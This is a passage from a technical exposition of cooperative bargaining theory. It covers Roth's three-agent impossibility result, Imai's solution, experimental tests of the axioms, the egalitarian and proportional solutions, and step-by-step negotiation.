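Unlike Nash's theorem, the Kalai–Smorodinsky theorem does not extend to more than two agents. Roth proved that for bargaining problems with three or more agents, no rule satisfies strong Pareto optimality, symmetry and restricted monotonicity. His result does not assume scale invariance, so comparing the agents' utilities would not avoid the impossibility.

The proof uses only two problems. With three agents and the disagreement point at (0, 0, 0), let S consist of the points (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), the lotteries between them, and every point the agents can reach from these by discarding utility. Agents 1 and 2 prefer different points, but both points give agent 3 a utility of 1. Any strongly Pareto optimal agreement is a lottery between the two points, so it also gives agent 3 a utility of 1.

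Let T be the larger set in which each agent's utility is between 0 and 1 and the three utilities sum to at most 2. T is symmetric, so a symmetric and strongly Pareto optimal rule must give everyone ⅔. The ideal point is (1, 1, 1) in both S and T, so restricted monotonicity requires that agent 3 get at least as much in T as in S, but he gets 1 in S and only ⅔ in T. The same argument works for more than three agents, with every agent after the second in the position of agent 3.

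In S, agent 3 gets high utility because it takes nothing from the others. The expansion lets agents 1 and 2 both do well at once, but only if agent 3 gives up some utility, and symmetry then entitles him to no more than the others.

In S, the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) ends at (½, ½, ½), since agents 1 and 2 can have no more than 1 between them. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects this point, although agent 3 could have 1 without reducing anyone else's utility. When S grows to T, everyone rises to ⅔. The rule keeps monotonicity here by giving agent 3 only half of their possible utility in S, and it satisfies only weak Pareto optimality. If agents cannot throw utility away, as in Roth's original S, the rule does worse and selects the disagreement point, (0, 0, 0).

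The last step of the two-agent proof fails with three agents. If agent 2 can get more than t while agent 1 gets t, a lottery between that agreement and agent 1's best agreement can give both more than t. With three agents, there may be no lottery that turns agent 3's surplus into gains for agents 1 and 2.

Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, fixed the rule by letting agents who can still gain do so after the line leaves the feasible set. His solution measures each agent's gain as a fraction of his largest possible gain and selects the agreement that makes the lowest fraction as high as possible. Ties are broken by the second-lowest fraction, and so on. In S this gives (½, ½, 1), because all three agents rise together to ½ and then agent 3 continues alone. With two agents, the result is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

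Imai showed that this is the only rule that satisfies strong Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance, contraction independence when the ideal point is unchanged, and a form of individual monotonicity restricted to what he called comparable domains. The restriction on individual monotonicity is unavoidable because Roth's theorem also applies to Imai's rule. When S grows to T, agent 3's payoff under the rule falls from 1 to ⅔, while the payoffs of agents 1 and 2 rise from ½ to ⅔.

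An arbitrator with three parties must therefore either leave some of agent 3's possible utility unused or give it to him now and take it away later. If the parties expect their options to grow, leaving it unused means nobody will want to block the growth. If they don't, it is hard to explain to agent 3 why he should go without something nobody else could use.

### What people do in the laboratory

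Roth mentions that H. W. Crott, a German researcher, proposed the same rule as Raiffa in 1971, based on his own bargaining experiments. Later experiments have given the rule less support.

Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-person bargaining*, assigned ten pairs of male undergraduates to each of three conditions. The two men in a pair sat across a table from each other, talked freely, and received a sum of money if they could agree how to divide it. In the first condition they divided one dollar. In the second they divided one dollar, but player I could take at most 60 cents. In the third they divided 60 poker chips, worth 2 cents each to player I and 1 cent each to player II.

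In the second condition the ideal gains are 60 cents and one dollar, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives player I 37.5 cents and player II 62.5. The Nash solution gives each 50, because the cap removes only agreements that would not have been chosen without it. All ten pairs split the dollar equally, as all ten had without the cap. In the third condition a scale-invariant and symmetric rule gives each player 30 chips, worth 60 cents to player I and 30 to player II. All ten pairs instead gave player I 20 chips and player II 40, so each player earned 40 cents.

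Nydegger and Owen took the second condition as support for contraction independence over individual monotonicity. The result is good evidence against the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but it does not violate individual monotonicity. Removing the cap improves player I's options and leaves player II's ideal gain at one dollar, so the axiom requires that player I not get less. He got 50 cents with and without the cap. The Kalai–Smorodinsky prediction of 37.5 cents for player I under the cap also depends on scale invariance, which the third condition contradicts. People who split money equally can satisfy both contraction independence and individual monotonicity, because they compare one person's gain with another's.

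The stakes were small, the subjects were much alike, and an equal split of a dollar is so obvious that the experiment may not have been a good test of the cap's effect. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, used more complicated problems, with 102 subjects in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. Each subject ran an imaginary chicken farm and earned a euro cent or a yen for every egg. In each round, two randomly matched farmers had five minutes to divide 150 hens, and they could chat and exchange offers freely. If they failed to agree, each received a fixed number of hens, often much larger for one than for the other.

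The problem had 12 versions. In some, one farmer's hens laid twice as many eggs. In others, one farmer paid a 66% tax on earnings above a limit, which shrank the feasible set. In most of the taxed versions, the limit was high enough that the tax did not affect the agreements usually reached without it, so contraction independence required those agreements to stay the same. In two versions the limit was too low for that, and individual monotonicity required that the taxed farmer not gain from the tax.

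| Axiom | Nydegger and Owen | Navarro and Veszteg |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | All 30 pairs shared out everything | 86% of pairs agreed, and 99% of agreements used all the hens |
| Symmetry | 10 of 10 pairs split equally | 94 of 105 pairs with identical farms split equally |
| Scale invariance | 0 of 10 pairs obeyed | A farmer got about 16 fewer hens for each extra egg his hens laid |
| Contraction independence | 10 of 10 pairs obeyed | Taxes above the usual agreement cost the taxed farmer 2.6 units, barely distinguishable from nothing |
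| Individual monotonicity | No pair violated it | Taxes that cut into the usual agreement cost the taxed farmer a further 11 units |
| Nobody ends below disagreement | No pair violated it | 85% of agreements obeyed |

A unit is a cent or a yen, and a typical equal split gave each farmer 75 to 100 units. The result for individual monotonicity comes from a regression that pools all the versions. When Navarro and Veszteg compared the versions in pairs, one of the low-limit taxes lowered the taxed farmer's earnings in both cities, and the other lowered them in Tokyo but not in Paris. A repeat with 84 new subjects, who divided tokens instead of hens, produced broadly the same results.

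In the main experiment, the taxed farmer's partner earned about 10 units more under the low-limit taxes. Individual monotonicity allows this gain, but strong monotonicity requires that no one gain when the feasible set shrinks. When the experiment was repeated with tokens, the gain was 7.5 units and not statistically significant, so the evidence against strong monotonicity is weak.

The support for individual monotonicity is also weaker than it looks because the researchers set every tax limit at the earnings that the Nash solution gives the taxed farmer without the tax. The Nash solution therefore predicts no change in any of the comparisons and never conflicts with individual monotonicity. The same is true of the 60-cent cap. Neither experiment tested a case like S and T, where an agent whose options have improved gets less under the Nash solution. The experiments show that people don't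 follow the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but not whether people would accept the loss that Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to.

Both solutions predicted the farmers' agreements poorly. The Nash solution matched 28% of them and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution 13%, while equal earnings matched 46%. A rule called deal-me-out came closest to the agreements on average. It gives both sides equal earnings unless that would put one of them below his disagreement payoff, in which case he gets that payoff and his partner gets the rest.

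Some better-placed farmers accepted an equal split even though they would have had more by walking away. When an equal split required the better-placed farmer to give up 17% of what he could have had without a deal, 32% of agreements were equal splits. That share fell to about 19% when he had to give up 44%, and to zero at 62%. The theories of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky exclude such agreements, since both assume that nobody will accept less than the disagreement outcome.

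Shrinking the feasible set may matter more when the bargainers have unequal status. Banerjee (2020), in *Effect of reduced opportunities on bargaining outcomes*, called the earlier evidence on contractions inconclusive and ran an experiment in which the bargainers differed in status. He reported that contractions affect agreements through a behavioural channel that he identified. This is hard to reconcile with the ten identical splits under the 60-cent cap, unless the cap had no effect because those players saw each other as equals.

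Nydegger and Owen's players and the farmers also knew exactly what each chip was worth to the other side. Someone who can't see the other side's payoff can't equalise earnings, so scale invariance might hold up better when payoffs are private. In a separate laboratory study, *On scale invariance*, Navarro and Veszteg varied what bargainers knew about each other to find out whether people bargain over utilities, as the axioms assume, or over things they can observe, such as money.

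## Rules under which no expansion hurts anyone

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an agent can still lose from an expansion that raises the other agent's ideal utility. Strong monotonicity rules out this loss too, because it requires that no expansion of the feasible set hurt any agent. Some rules satisfy it, but all of them sometimes choose an outcome where one agent could gain without hurting the others.

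### Two rectangles

Let the disagreement point be (0, 0). In one problem, agent 1 can get any utility up to 2 and agent 2 any utility up to 1, whatever the other gets. The feasible set is a rectangle, and its corner (2, 1) is the only strongly Pareto optimal agreement. In a second problem the limits are swapped, so the only strongly Pareto optimal agreement is (1, 2).

Let T be the smallest convex set that contains both rectangles, with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2). A strongly Pareto optimal rule gives agent 1 a utility of 2 in the first rectangle, so strong monotonicity requires that she get at least 2 in T. By the same argument with the second rectangle, agent 2 must also get at least 2. But the two utilities add up to at most 3 in T, so the agents cannot both get 2. Therefore, no rule satisfies both strong monotonicity and strong Pareto optimality.

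The proof doesn't assume symmetry, so it also applies to rules that favour one agent. Kıbrıs describes a serial dictatorial rule, which maximises agent 1's utility and then, among the agreements that are best for her, maximises agent 2's. He lists it as strongly monotonic, but it isn't, because it selects (1, 2) in the second rectangle and (2, 1) in T, so agent 2's utility falls from 2 to 1.

In an example from the economist Hervé Moulin, Alice, Bob and Carl share some tennis rackets. Alice is happy to hit a ball against a wall, so she gets a utility of 1 whenever she has a racket. Bob and Carl only enjoy playing against someone, so a single racket is useless to them. The rule makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. With one racket, Bob and Carl get nothing however it is shared, so Alice has it all the time. With two rackets, any two of the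 three can play each other. The rule now has each pair play a third of the time, so everyone plays two thirds of the time, and Alice's utility falls from 1 to ⅔.

With two rackets, Alice could still play all the time while Bob and Carl take turns against her, which would give them ½ each. She is worse off because all three are now in the same position, and a symmetric rule has to treat them alike. To avoid this, a symmetric rule would have had to give her no more than ⅔ when there was only one racket, leaving it unused a third of the time.

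### Equal gains

The egalitarian solution is the point of S that gives all agents the largest equal gain over the disagreement point. It selects (1, 1) in both rectangles and (1½, 1½) in T. In the first rectangle, it leaves agent 1 with 1 although she could have 2 without making agent 2 worse off, and this waste allows both agents to gain when the set grows to T.

The egalitarian solution removes Ben's reason to keep the concert secret. Without the concert, all three rules in the table give Anna and Ben 2 each.

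| Rule | Chance that they go to the concert | Anna's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 90% | 5.5 | 1.65 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 62.5% | 4.13 | 2.06 |
| Egalitarian solution | 31% | 2.54 | 2.54 |

The egalitarian solution satisfies strong monotonicity, since a larger feasible set reaches at least as far along the line of equal gains. It is the only strongly monotonic rule that also satisfies weak Pareto optimality, symmetry and what Kıbrıs calls translation invariance, which means that adding a constant to an agent's utility adds the same constant to that agent's outcome. Translation invariance is weaker than scale invariance, because it covers changes of zero point but not of unit.

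To prove this, let F be any rule that satisfies the four axioms, and choose zero points so that the disagreement point is (0, 0). The egalitarian solution of S is then some point (t, t).

The square with corners (0, 0), (t, 0), (t, t) and (0, t) lies inside S because the agents can throw utility away. By symmetry and weak Pareto optimality, F selects (t, t) in the square. Strong monotonicity then guarantees each agent at least t in S.

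It remains to show that neither agent gets more than t. They cannot both get more, because they could then discard utility and reach a point with equal gains above t. So suppose that F gives agent 1 more than t and agent 2 exactly t. Choose δ > 0 small enough that agent 1 gets more than t + δ, and let S′ be S enlarged just enough to include the point (t + δ, t + δ).

In S′, no other agreement is at least as good for both agents as (t + δ, t + δ). Every new agreement is either a lottery between that point and a point of S, or worse than such a lottery. The lottery could match (t + δ, t + δ) for both agents only if the point of S gave both more than t, and no point of S does. By the argument with the square, F guarantees both agents at least t + δ in S′, so it must select (t + δ, t + δ). But F gave agent 1 more than t + δ in S, so the expansion makes her worse off, which contradicts strong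 monotonicity. F must therefore select (t, t) in S.

The same steps work for any number of agents, with a cube in place of the square when there are three. The theorem therefore avoids the problem that the Kalai–Smorodinsky theorem has with a third agent.

### Kalai's theorem

Without symmetry, the agents can gain in some other fixed ratio. A proportional solution assigns each agent a positive weight and selects the last point of S at which the gains are in proportion to the weights. With weights 2 and 1, agent 1 always gains twice as much as agent 2. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, characterised these rules. Carvalho (2021), in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity*, states the theorem in a sharper form that he credits to Roth. With the disagreement point at zero, and for any number of agents, a rule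 is proportional if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

- Homogeneity: multiplying every agent's utility by the same positive number multiplies the outcome by that number.
- Strong individual rationality: every agent gets more than his disagreement utility.
- Contraction independence, as in Nash's theorem.
- Individual monotonicity: an agent does not lose when S grows, provided that the growth adds nothing to what the others could have if he got zero. With two agents this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky axiom.
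- Continuity: if a sequence of feasible sets approaches S, the outcomes approach the outcome in S.

The theorem does not assume strong monotonicity or Pareto optimality, but it implies strong monotonicity and weak Pareto optimality. Proportional solutions also give the same result whether the agents bargain once or in stages.

The theorem fails without continuity. Carvalho constructs a two-agent rule that satisfies the other four axioms. In one version, the rule gives agent 1 her ideal utility and agent 2 half as much, if that is feasible. Otherwise it selects the best agreement at which agent 2 gets a quarter of what agent 1 gets. In the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), the outcome is (1, ½). Adding the option (1.01, 0) raises agent 1's ideal utility to 1.01, which she can have only if agent 2 gets nothing. The outcome moves to about (1.007, 0.252), so this small expansion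 roughly halves agent 2's utility. Individual monotonicity allows this because agent 1's ideal utility has risen.

The rule relies on feasible sets with an edge parallel to an axis, where one agent's utility can change without lowering the other's. Carvalho proves that if no feasible set has such an edge, continuity follows from the other four axioms.

Kalai's list can include both contraction independence and individual monotonicity because it leaves out scale invariance. Strong monotonicity implies contraction independence, or nearly does. If T shrinks to S and the old agreement is still available, strong monotonicity implies that nobody gains. Any change in the outcome would therefore hurt someone and benefit nobody, even though the agents could have kept the old agreement. Samet (1985), in *An Axiomatization of the Egalitarian Solutions*, describes monotonicity combined with Pareto optimality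 as a stronger requirement than contraction independence.

Luce and Raiffa's example therefore counts against the egalitarian solution as much as against Nash's. If every agreement worth more than 2 to Ben is no longer available, the egalitarian solution stays at (2, 2), so someone who thinks Ben should now get less than Anna has no reason to prefer it to Nash's.

### What the guarantee costs

The egalitarian solution requires a common scale of utility. In the tariff example, doubling the EU's utility function raised the tariff from ½ to ⅔, so the EU got a third of what there was to share instead of half. Multiplying the function by 100 would leave the EU with about 1%. Agents also have a reason to understate their gains if the arbitrator relies on their reports.

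No other rule avoids this problem while treating both agents reasonably. Suppose that a rule for two agents satisfies scale invariance, weak Pareto optimality and strong monotonicity. In the square with corner (1, 1), weak Pareto optimality gives at least one agent, say agent 1, a utility of 1. Changing the units of utility turns this square into any other rectangle, so by scale invariance agent 1 gets the most she can in every rectangle.

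Let S be any feasible set, and take a lottery that almost always picks agent 1's best agreement and occasionally picks one that both agents like. This lottery gives agent 1 slightly less than her ideal utility and gives agent 2 a little. S contains the long, thin rectangle with its corner at these utilities, so strong monotonicity guarantees agent 1 nearly her ideal utility in S. We can make the shortfall as small as we like, so she must get her full ideal utility. When the agents divide a good that both want, agent 2 therefore gets nothing.

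Kıbrıs describes a rule of this kind, the dictatorial rule, which gives one agent the most he can get while the others stay at their disagreement utilities. It satisfies all three axioms. A rule that satisfies strong monotonicity and weak Pareto optimality without a dictator has to compare utilities between agents.

The second drawback is waste. In a rectangle with its corner at (100, 1), the egalitarian solution is (1, 1), so agent 1 forgoes 99 units that he could have had without any loss to agent 2. This happens only if S has an edge parallel to an axis. If one agent's gain can always be turned into a gain for the others, however inefficiently, the egalitarian solution is strongly Pareto optimal. Carvalho considers this the natural case, because it arises when more of the good is better for everyone.

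But even when the egalitarian solution is strongly Pareto optimal, equalizing gains can sacrifice a lot of total utility. Suppose that Bob and Carl each get a utility of 0.1, instead of nothing, from hitting a ball against a wall. With one racket, the egalitarian solution gives it to Alice less than 5% of the time and to Bob and Carl about 48% of the time each, which leaves all three with a utility of about 0.05. If the concert were worth 60 to Anna instead of 6, she and Ben would go to it about 3% of the time. The more she enjoys it, the less often they go, because she needs less time there to match Ben's gain. Unlike the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, the egalitarian solution also doesn't guarantee half of one's ideal gain.

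### Can the scale mean anything?

Vartiainen (2012) argues in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program* that the egalitarian solution is "hard to justify on behavioral grounds" because it is not scale invariant, and he concludes that strong monotonicity is too demanding. Choices do not fix the unit of anyone's utility, so an arbitrator who observed all the agents' choices would still not know which gains to call equal.

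Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, contrasts this view with another, whose leading example he takes to be Kalai's 1977 paper. If two people divide a pie and utility measures how much each would pay for his share, their utilities have a common unit, so it makes sense to equate or add them.

Measuring gains in money makes them comparable, but the choice of solution matters less if the agents can also pay each other. Suppose agent 1 would pay €2 for the whole pie and agent 2 would pay €1, and each values a share in proportion to its size. Without payments, the egalitarian solution gives agent 1 a third of the pie, and each agent gains about 67 cents. With payments, agent 1 can take the whole pie and give agent 2 €1, so each gains €1. Because money transfers one for one, S is now a symmetric triangle, and the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky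 and egalitarian solutions all select its midpoint. The choice between them still matters when the agents cannot pay each other, or when a euro is worth much more to one of them.

A common unit doesn't settle the moral question either. Rachmilevitch points out that scale invariance can itself be a principle of justice, under which nobody's share of the pie should depend on how intensely the other person wants it. An arbitrator could accept that willingness to pay is comparable and still think it wrong to give less pie to the person who wants it more.

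Laboratory evidence gives some support to equal gains. The students who divided poker chips equalised their earnings, although equal earnings need not mean equal satisfaction. Their behaviour suggests that people will readily use a common scale if they have one, but it doesn't help an arbitrator choose one.

Chen and Maskin derive the egalitarian solution from Pareto efficiency, technological monotonicity, and a weak form of symmetry that applies only when the agents' utility functions are identical. Technological monotonicity requires that nobody lose when the functions that turn goods into utility improve. It covers fewer cases than strong monotonicity, which applies to every possible enlargement of S. The result suggests that the case for equal gains does not depend on the less realistic expansions.

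### When some agents can cooperate without the others

In a general cooperative game, unlike in a bargaining problem, smaller groups can reach their own agreements, so each coalition has its own feasible set. *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) extended the egalitarian and proportional solutions to these games.

In the symmetric version, every coalition pays each of its members the same dividend, and an agent's utility is the sum of the dividends from all the coalitions he belongs to. Suppose nobody can earn anything alone, agents 1 and 2 can earn 6 together, agent 3 can earn nothing with just one of them, and all three can earn 12. The coalition of agents 1 and 2 pays them 3 each. The coalition of all three has 6 left over and pays 2 each, so the outcome is (5, 5, 2). When money can move freely, as here, the rule gives the Shapley value, a standard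 way of dividing a group's earnings.

Samet and Kalai found that, given some other weak axioms, the egalitarian solutions are the only monotonic ones. Their practical argument for monotonicity is that it is necessary and sufficient for full cooperation when each player cares only about his own utility and can choose how fully to cooperate. Without it, a player might lose when his coalition could achieve more, which would give him a reason to hold back.

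Monotonicity ensures that members of the coalition whose options improve don't lose, but outsiders can. If agents 1 and 2 can earn 9 together instead of 6, and the total for all three is still 12, the dividends give (5½, 5½, 1). Agent 3 loses half of his payoff because the other two now gain less from including him.

These games involve comparisons of utility in the same way as bargaining. Samet compared the egalitarian solution with one by John Harsanyi, which chooses the units of utility separately for each game so that the equal division also has the highest total. He found that if the game's feasible sets can have corners, the axioms for Harsanyi's solution contradict one another. A corner has no single slope, so it doesn't fix a rate at which one agent's utility trades against another's. When Samet dropped scale invariance, the remaining axioms singled out the symmetric egalitarian solution.

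For two-person bargaining, Harsanyi's method leads to the Nash solution, which gives another way to see why that solution is not monotonic. When S grows to T in the example from Kalai and Smorodinsky, the Nash solution moves from (¾, ¾) to (1, 0.7). It weights the two agents' utilities equally in S, but in T it counts each unit of agent 2's utility as about 1.43 units of agent 1's, so agent 2's gain of 0.7 counts the same as agent 1's gain of 1. The weighted gains are equal in both cases, but the expansion changes the weights, and agent 2 ends up with less. The egalitarian solution fixes the weights in advance, so an expansion cannot change them to anyone's disadvantage.

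### The worst-off agent and the total

Someone who finds the drawbacks of equal gains unacceptable might settle for a weaker guarantee. Rachmilevitch (2019) proposed one in *Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution*. When the feasible set grows, the utility of the worst-off agent may fall only if the total utility of all agents rises, and vice versa. An expansion can still hurt some agents under this condition.

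A stronger demand would be that the total never fall, or that the lowest utility never fall. Rachmilevitch's *Tempered Utilitarianism, Tempered Egalitarianism, and the Nash Bargaining Solution* (2015) shows that no rule can meet either demand while guaranteeing each of two agents half of his ideal gain and selecting the ideal point whenever it is feasible. When the square grows to include (100, 0), for example, any such rule must give agent 1 at least 50, so the lowest utility falls by nearly half.

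With two agents, the Nash solution satisfies the weaker guarantee. If m is the lower utility and s is the total, the product of the two utilities is m(s − m). Since m is at most half of s, the product falls if either m or s falls and the other doesn't rise. The Nash product cannot fall when S grows, so if the lower utility or the total falls, the other must rise. For example, in the move from (¾, ¾) to (1, 0.7), the lower utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7 and the total rises from 1.5 to 1.7.

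The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails the test. If the square grows to include the option (1.5, 0), the solution moves from (1, 1) to (1.125, 0.75). The lower utility falls from 1 to 0.75, and the total falls from 2 to 1.875. Rachmilevitch proved that among two-agent rules that are scale invariant and select the ideal point when it is feasible, only the Nash solution passes.

In a related result, his 2012 paper shows that the Nash solution is the only continuous, scale-invariant rule for two agents that gives each at least the smaller of two payoffs: what he would get if gains were equal, and what he would get if the total were highest. In this sense the Nash solution is a compromise between the two ideals, even though it does not compare utilities between people.

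The compromise fails with three or more agents. The product of three utilities depends on more than the lowest one and the total, so the Nash solution can trade one better-off agent's utility against another's. Let the utilities a, b and c satisfy a + 2b + 3c ≤ 18. The Nash solution is (6, 3, 2), with a total of 11, although (8, 2, 2) is also feasible and has a total of 12. In the smaller problem where the agents can have at most 8, 2 and 2, the Nash solution is (8, 2, 2), because it gives every agent their maximum. When the options grow to the full set, the solution moves to (6, 3, 2). The total falls by 1, and the lowest utility is still 2.

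Every other rule that maximises a symmetric, strictly concave measure of welfare fails for the same reason. Rachmilevitch shows that for each such rule there is a feasible set of this shape in which the rule selects a point with a single worst-off agent. Another agreement in that set has a higher total and leaves this agent no worse off. If the agents start with only that second agreement and the points below it, the rule selects it. Expanding to the full set then lowers the total without raising the minimum.

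Rachmilevitch also proves that, with three or more agents, no scale-invariant rule that selects the ideal point whenever that point is feasible meets his guarantee. The egalitarian solution meets it because, under equal gains, the lowest utility and the total always rise and fall together. The rule that maximises total utility also meets it, as long as only one agreement has the highest total. Both rules need utilities to be measured on a common scale.

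## When the old agreement becomes the new starting point

In the examples so far, the disagreement point stayed fixed while the options grew. If agents failed to agree on how to use the new options, they lost the old agreement too. But when two people already have a contract, either can often refuse to change it and keep what it gives them.

### Bargaining from what is already agreed

Suppose the two agents in the example of S and T signed a contract for (¾, ¾) before S grew to T. They now bargain over T with (¾, ¾) as the disagreement point. The upper edge of T is y = 1 − 0.3x, so agent 2's gain over the contract is 0.25 − 0.3x. The Nash solution maximises (x − 0.75)(0.25 − 0.3x), which gives (0.792, 0.763). Both agents gain, whereas agent 2 lost when they bargained over T from (0, 0) and reached (1, 0.7).

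If the old agreement F(S, d) becomes the disagreement point, the new agreement is F(T, F(S, d)). Everyone then gets at least as much utility as under the old agreement, provided the rule is individually rational, meaning that it gives each agent at least his disagreement utility. This result requires no monotonicity axiom and no comparison of utilities. If nothing in T is better for everyone than the old agreement, the agents keep it.

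Anna and Ben's concert works the same way. If they have already committed to tossing a coin between the park and the cinema, their fallback is (2, 2). The Nash solution then gives Anna 3.17 and Ben 2.35, so Ben no longer has a reason to hide the concert from her. But he does have a reason to commit early, because if Anna hears of the concert before they settle on the coin toss, she gets 5.5 and he gets 1.65. Anna would therefore like to delay committing if she expects better options to turn up.

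### The order in which options arrive

The outcome now depends on the order in which the options became available. Suppose Anna and Ben first learn of two of their three options, reach a binding agreement using the Nash solution, and then learn of the third.

| Options known first | First agreement (Anna, Ben) | Option added later | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and cinema | (2, 2) | Concert | (3.17, 2.35) |
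| Cinema and concert | (5.5, 1.65) | Park | (5.5, 1.65) |
| Park and concert | (6, 1.5) | Cinema | (6, 1.5) |

In the last row, both prefer the concert to the park, so they agree on the concert. Ben would prefer the cinema, but Anna can hold him to the contract. The final feasible set is the same in all three rows, yet Ben's utility ranges from 1.5 to 2.35. Whoever controls the agenda can therefore influence the result, even though no step makes anyone worse off.

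People still have reasons to negotiate in stages. Arévalo (2004), in *Gradual Nash Bargaining with Endogenous Agenda*, models talks in which the agreement from the previous stage stands if a later stage fails. He argues that the main advantage of negotiating this way is a lower risk of the whole process breaking down, and cites Robert Axelrod's suggestion that countries divide a disarmament treaty into many small steps.

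Dividing a resource in very small steps can change the outcome of the Nash solution. Suppose that the EU and the candidate country share a fund of one unit, and that the EU's utility is its share while the candidate's is the square root of its share. If they bargain over the whole fund at once, the candidate gets a third, as in the tariff example. Suppose instead that the fund grows from zero in tiny increments, with each division binding before the next. Over a tiny increment the square root is almost a straight line, so the Nash solution, which is scale-invariant and symmetric, splits the increment equally, and each side ends up with half of the fund.

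*Bargaining with an Agenda* (O'Neill, Samet and colleagues, 2001) characterised a solution of this gradual kind. It is ordinal, meaning that the agreement stays the same under any change to an agent's utility scale that preserves the ranking of outcomes, which is a stronger property than scale invariance. However, the solution depends on the whole agenda, so a different agenda can lead to a different agreement.

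### Kalai's step-by-step axiom

An arbitrator who doesn't want the agenda to matter can require that the agents reach the same result with or without an intermediate agreement. Kalai introduced this axiom in 1977 as step-by-step negotiations. If S lies inside T, it requires

F(T, d) = F(T, F(S, d)),

as long as T contains something better for everyone than F(S, d). The agents can then solve a small problem first and treat its solution as the starting point for the large one.

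| Rule | Bargaining over T from (0, 0) | Agreeing on S first, then on T |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | (1, 0.7) | (0.792, 0.763) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | (0.769, 0.769) | (0.792, 0.763) |
| Egalitarian solution | (0.769, 0.769) | (0.769, 0.769) |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions agree in the last column because the part of T above (¾, ¾) is a triangle. Both violate the axiom. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, agent 1 benefits from the intermediate agreement.

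Together with individual rationality, the axiom implies strong monotonicity. When S grows to T, the axiom requires that F(T, d) equal F(T, F(S, d)), which by individual rationality gives everyone at least F(S, d). Nobody loses from the expansion, even if the old agreement was never binding.

The axiom also leads to the proportional solutions, under which the agents' gains always have the same ratio. The proof below adapts steps from *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2012). Let F satisfy the step-by-step axiom, weak Pareto optimality and translation invariance. Suppose also that F gives every agent strictly more than their disagreement payoff and does not depend on agreements that leave someone below theirs. Choose the zero points of utility so that d = (0, 0).

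Suppose the agents can choose any division of a total utility of at most 1, and let p be the point that F selects. If the limit rises to 2, the axiom lets them start from p. They can then add a total of 1, which is the original problem with p as its zero point, so F adds p again and selects 2p. Repeating the argument gives 3p for a limit of 3, and splitting the limit of 1 into two steps of ½ gives ½p for a limit of ½. By monotonicity, F selects rp for every limit r.

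Let S be any feasible set and rp a point inside it, short of the frontier. S contains the rectangle with its corner at rp. Suppose F selected some other point x in that rectangle. The agents could go on from x to the problem with limit r, where the axiom requires them to reach rp. Since F gives everyone more than the starting point, both agents would be better off at rp than at x, and weak Pareto optimality would rule out x. So F selects rp in the rectangle.

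The axiom therefore allows bargaining over S to start from rp, and each agent gets at least that much. This holds for every rp inside S, so each agent gets at least his utility at the last point of S in the direction of p. If S has no edge parallel to an axis, no other agreement gives both agents at least as much as this point, so F must select it. Continuity extends the result to the remaining sets.

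Strong monotonicity alone allows the ratio of gains to vary. Bossert and Peters (1999), in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, discuss monotone path solutions, which follow a fixed rising curve from the disagreement point until it leaves the feasible set. For example, two agents could gain equally until each has gained 1, after which agent 1 gains twice as fast as agent 2. With a total of 5 to share, they get (3, 2). If they first agree on how to share 2, they get (1, 1), and restarting the curve from there leads to (2.67, 2.33). Only a straight line gives the same division wherever the agents restart.

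Rachmilevitch's later paper, *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* (2021), uses a weaker form of the axiom. Only two solutions satisfy it together with several classical axioms, including weak Pareto optimality. They are the egalitarian solution and the rule that maximises total utility without putting anyone below their disagreement payoff. When the agents bargain from (0, 0), the second rule selects (¾, ¾) in S and (1, 0.7) in T, so the weaker axiom no longer protects agent 2 from getting less in T than in S.

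### Agreeing before the options are known

Kalai's axiom covers agents who know their options at each stage. Rachmilevitch asks what agents can do while they wait to find out. Suppose that Anna and Ben don't yet know if the concert will take place. They will settle their plans when they know, but if they quarrel in the meantime, both end up at home with nothing. They would like a contract that gives each of them something if they quarrel, but that contract would also become the fallback for the later talks.

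Under the Nash solution, no such contract is neutral. Without one, they get (2, 2) if there is no concert and (5.5, 1.65) if there is. A fallback of (1, 1) leaves the no-concert outcome unchanged but moves the concert outcome to (4.33, 2), so Anna would object. A fallback of (1, 0.3) leaves the concert outcome unchanged but moves the no-concert outcome to (2.35, 1.65), so Ben would object. A fallback that changed neither outcome would have to lie on both the line from (0, 0) to (2, 2) and the line from (0, 0) to (5.5, 1.65), which meet only at (0, 0). Under the egalitarian solution, the fallback (1, 1) changes neither outcome.

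Rachmilevitch's axiom of interim improvement applies when the feasible set may turn out to be either S or a larger set T. It requires that there always be a neutral fallback that is better than disagreement for everyone. He proved that the proportional solutions are the only ones that satisfy this axiom together with individual rationality, translation invariance and continuity in the feasible set. The agents don't have to agree on how likely the concert is, since the contract doesn't change the outcome whether or not the concert happens.

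He acknowledges that this axiom is demanding. A reasonable objection is that Anna and Ben could simply sign a contract with one clause for each case. He replies that such contracts may be complicated and costly, and that they take effect only once the uncertainty is resolved, so they offer no protection if talks break down earlier.

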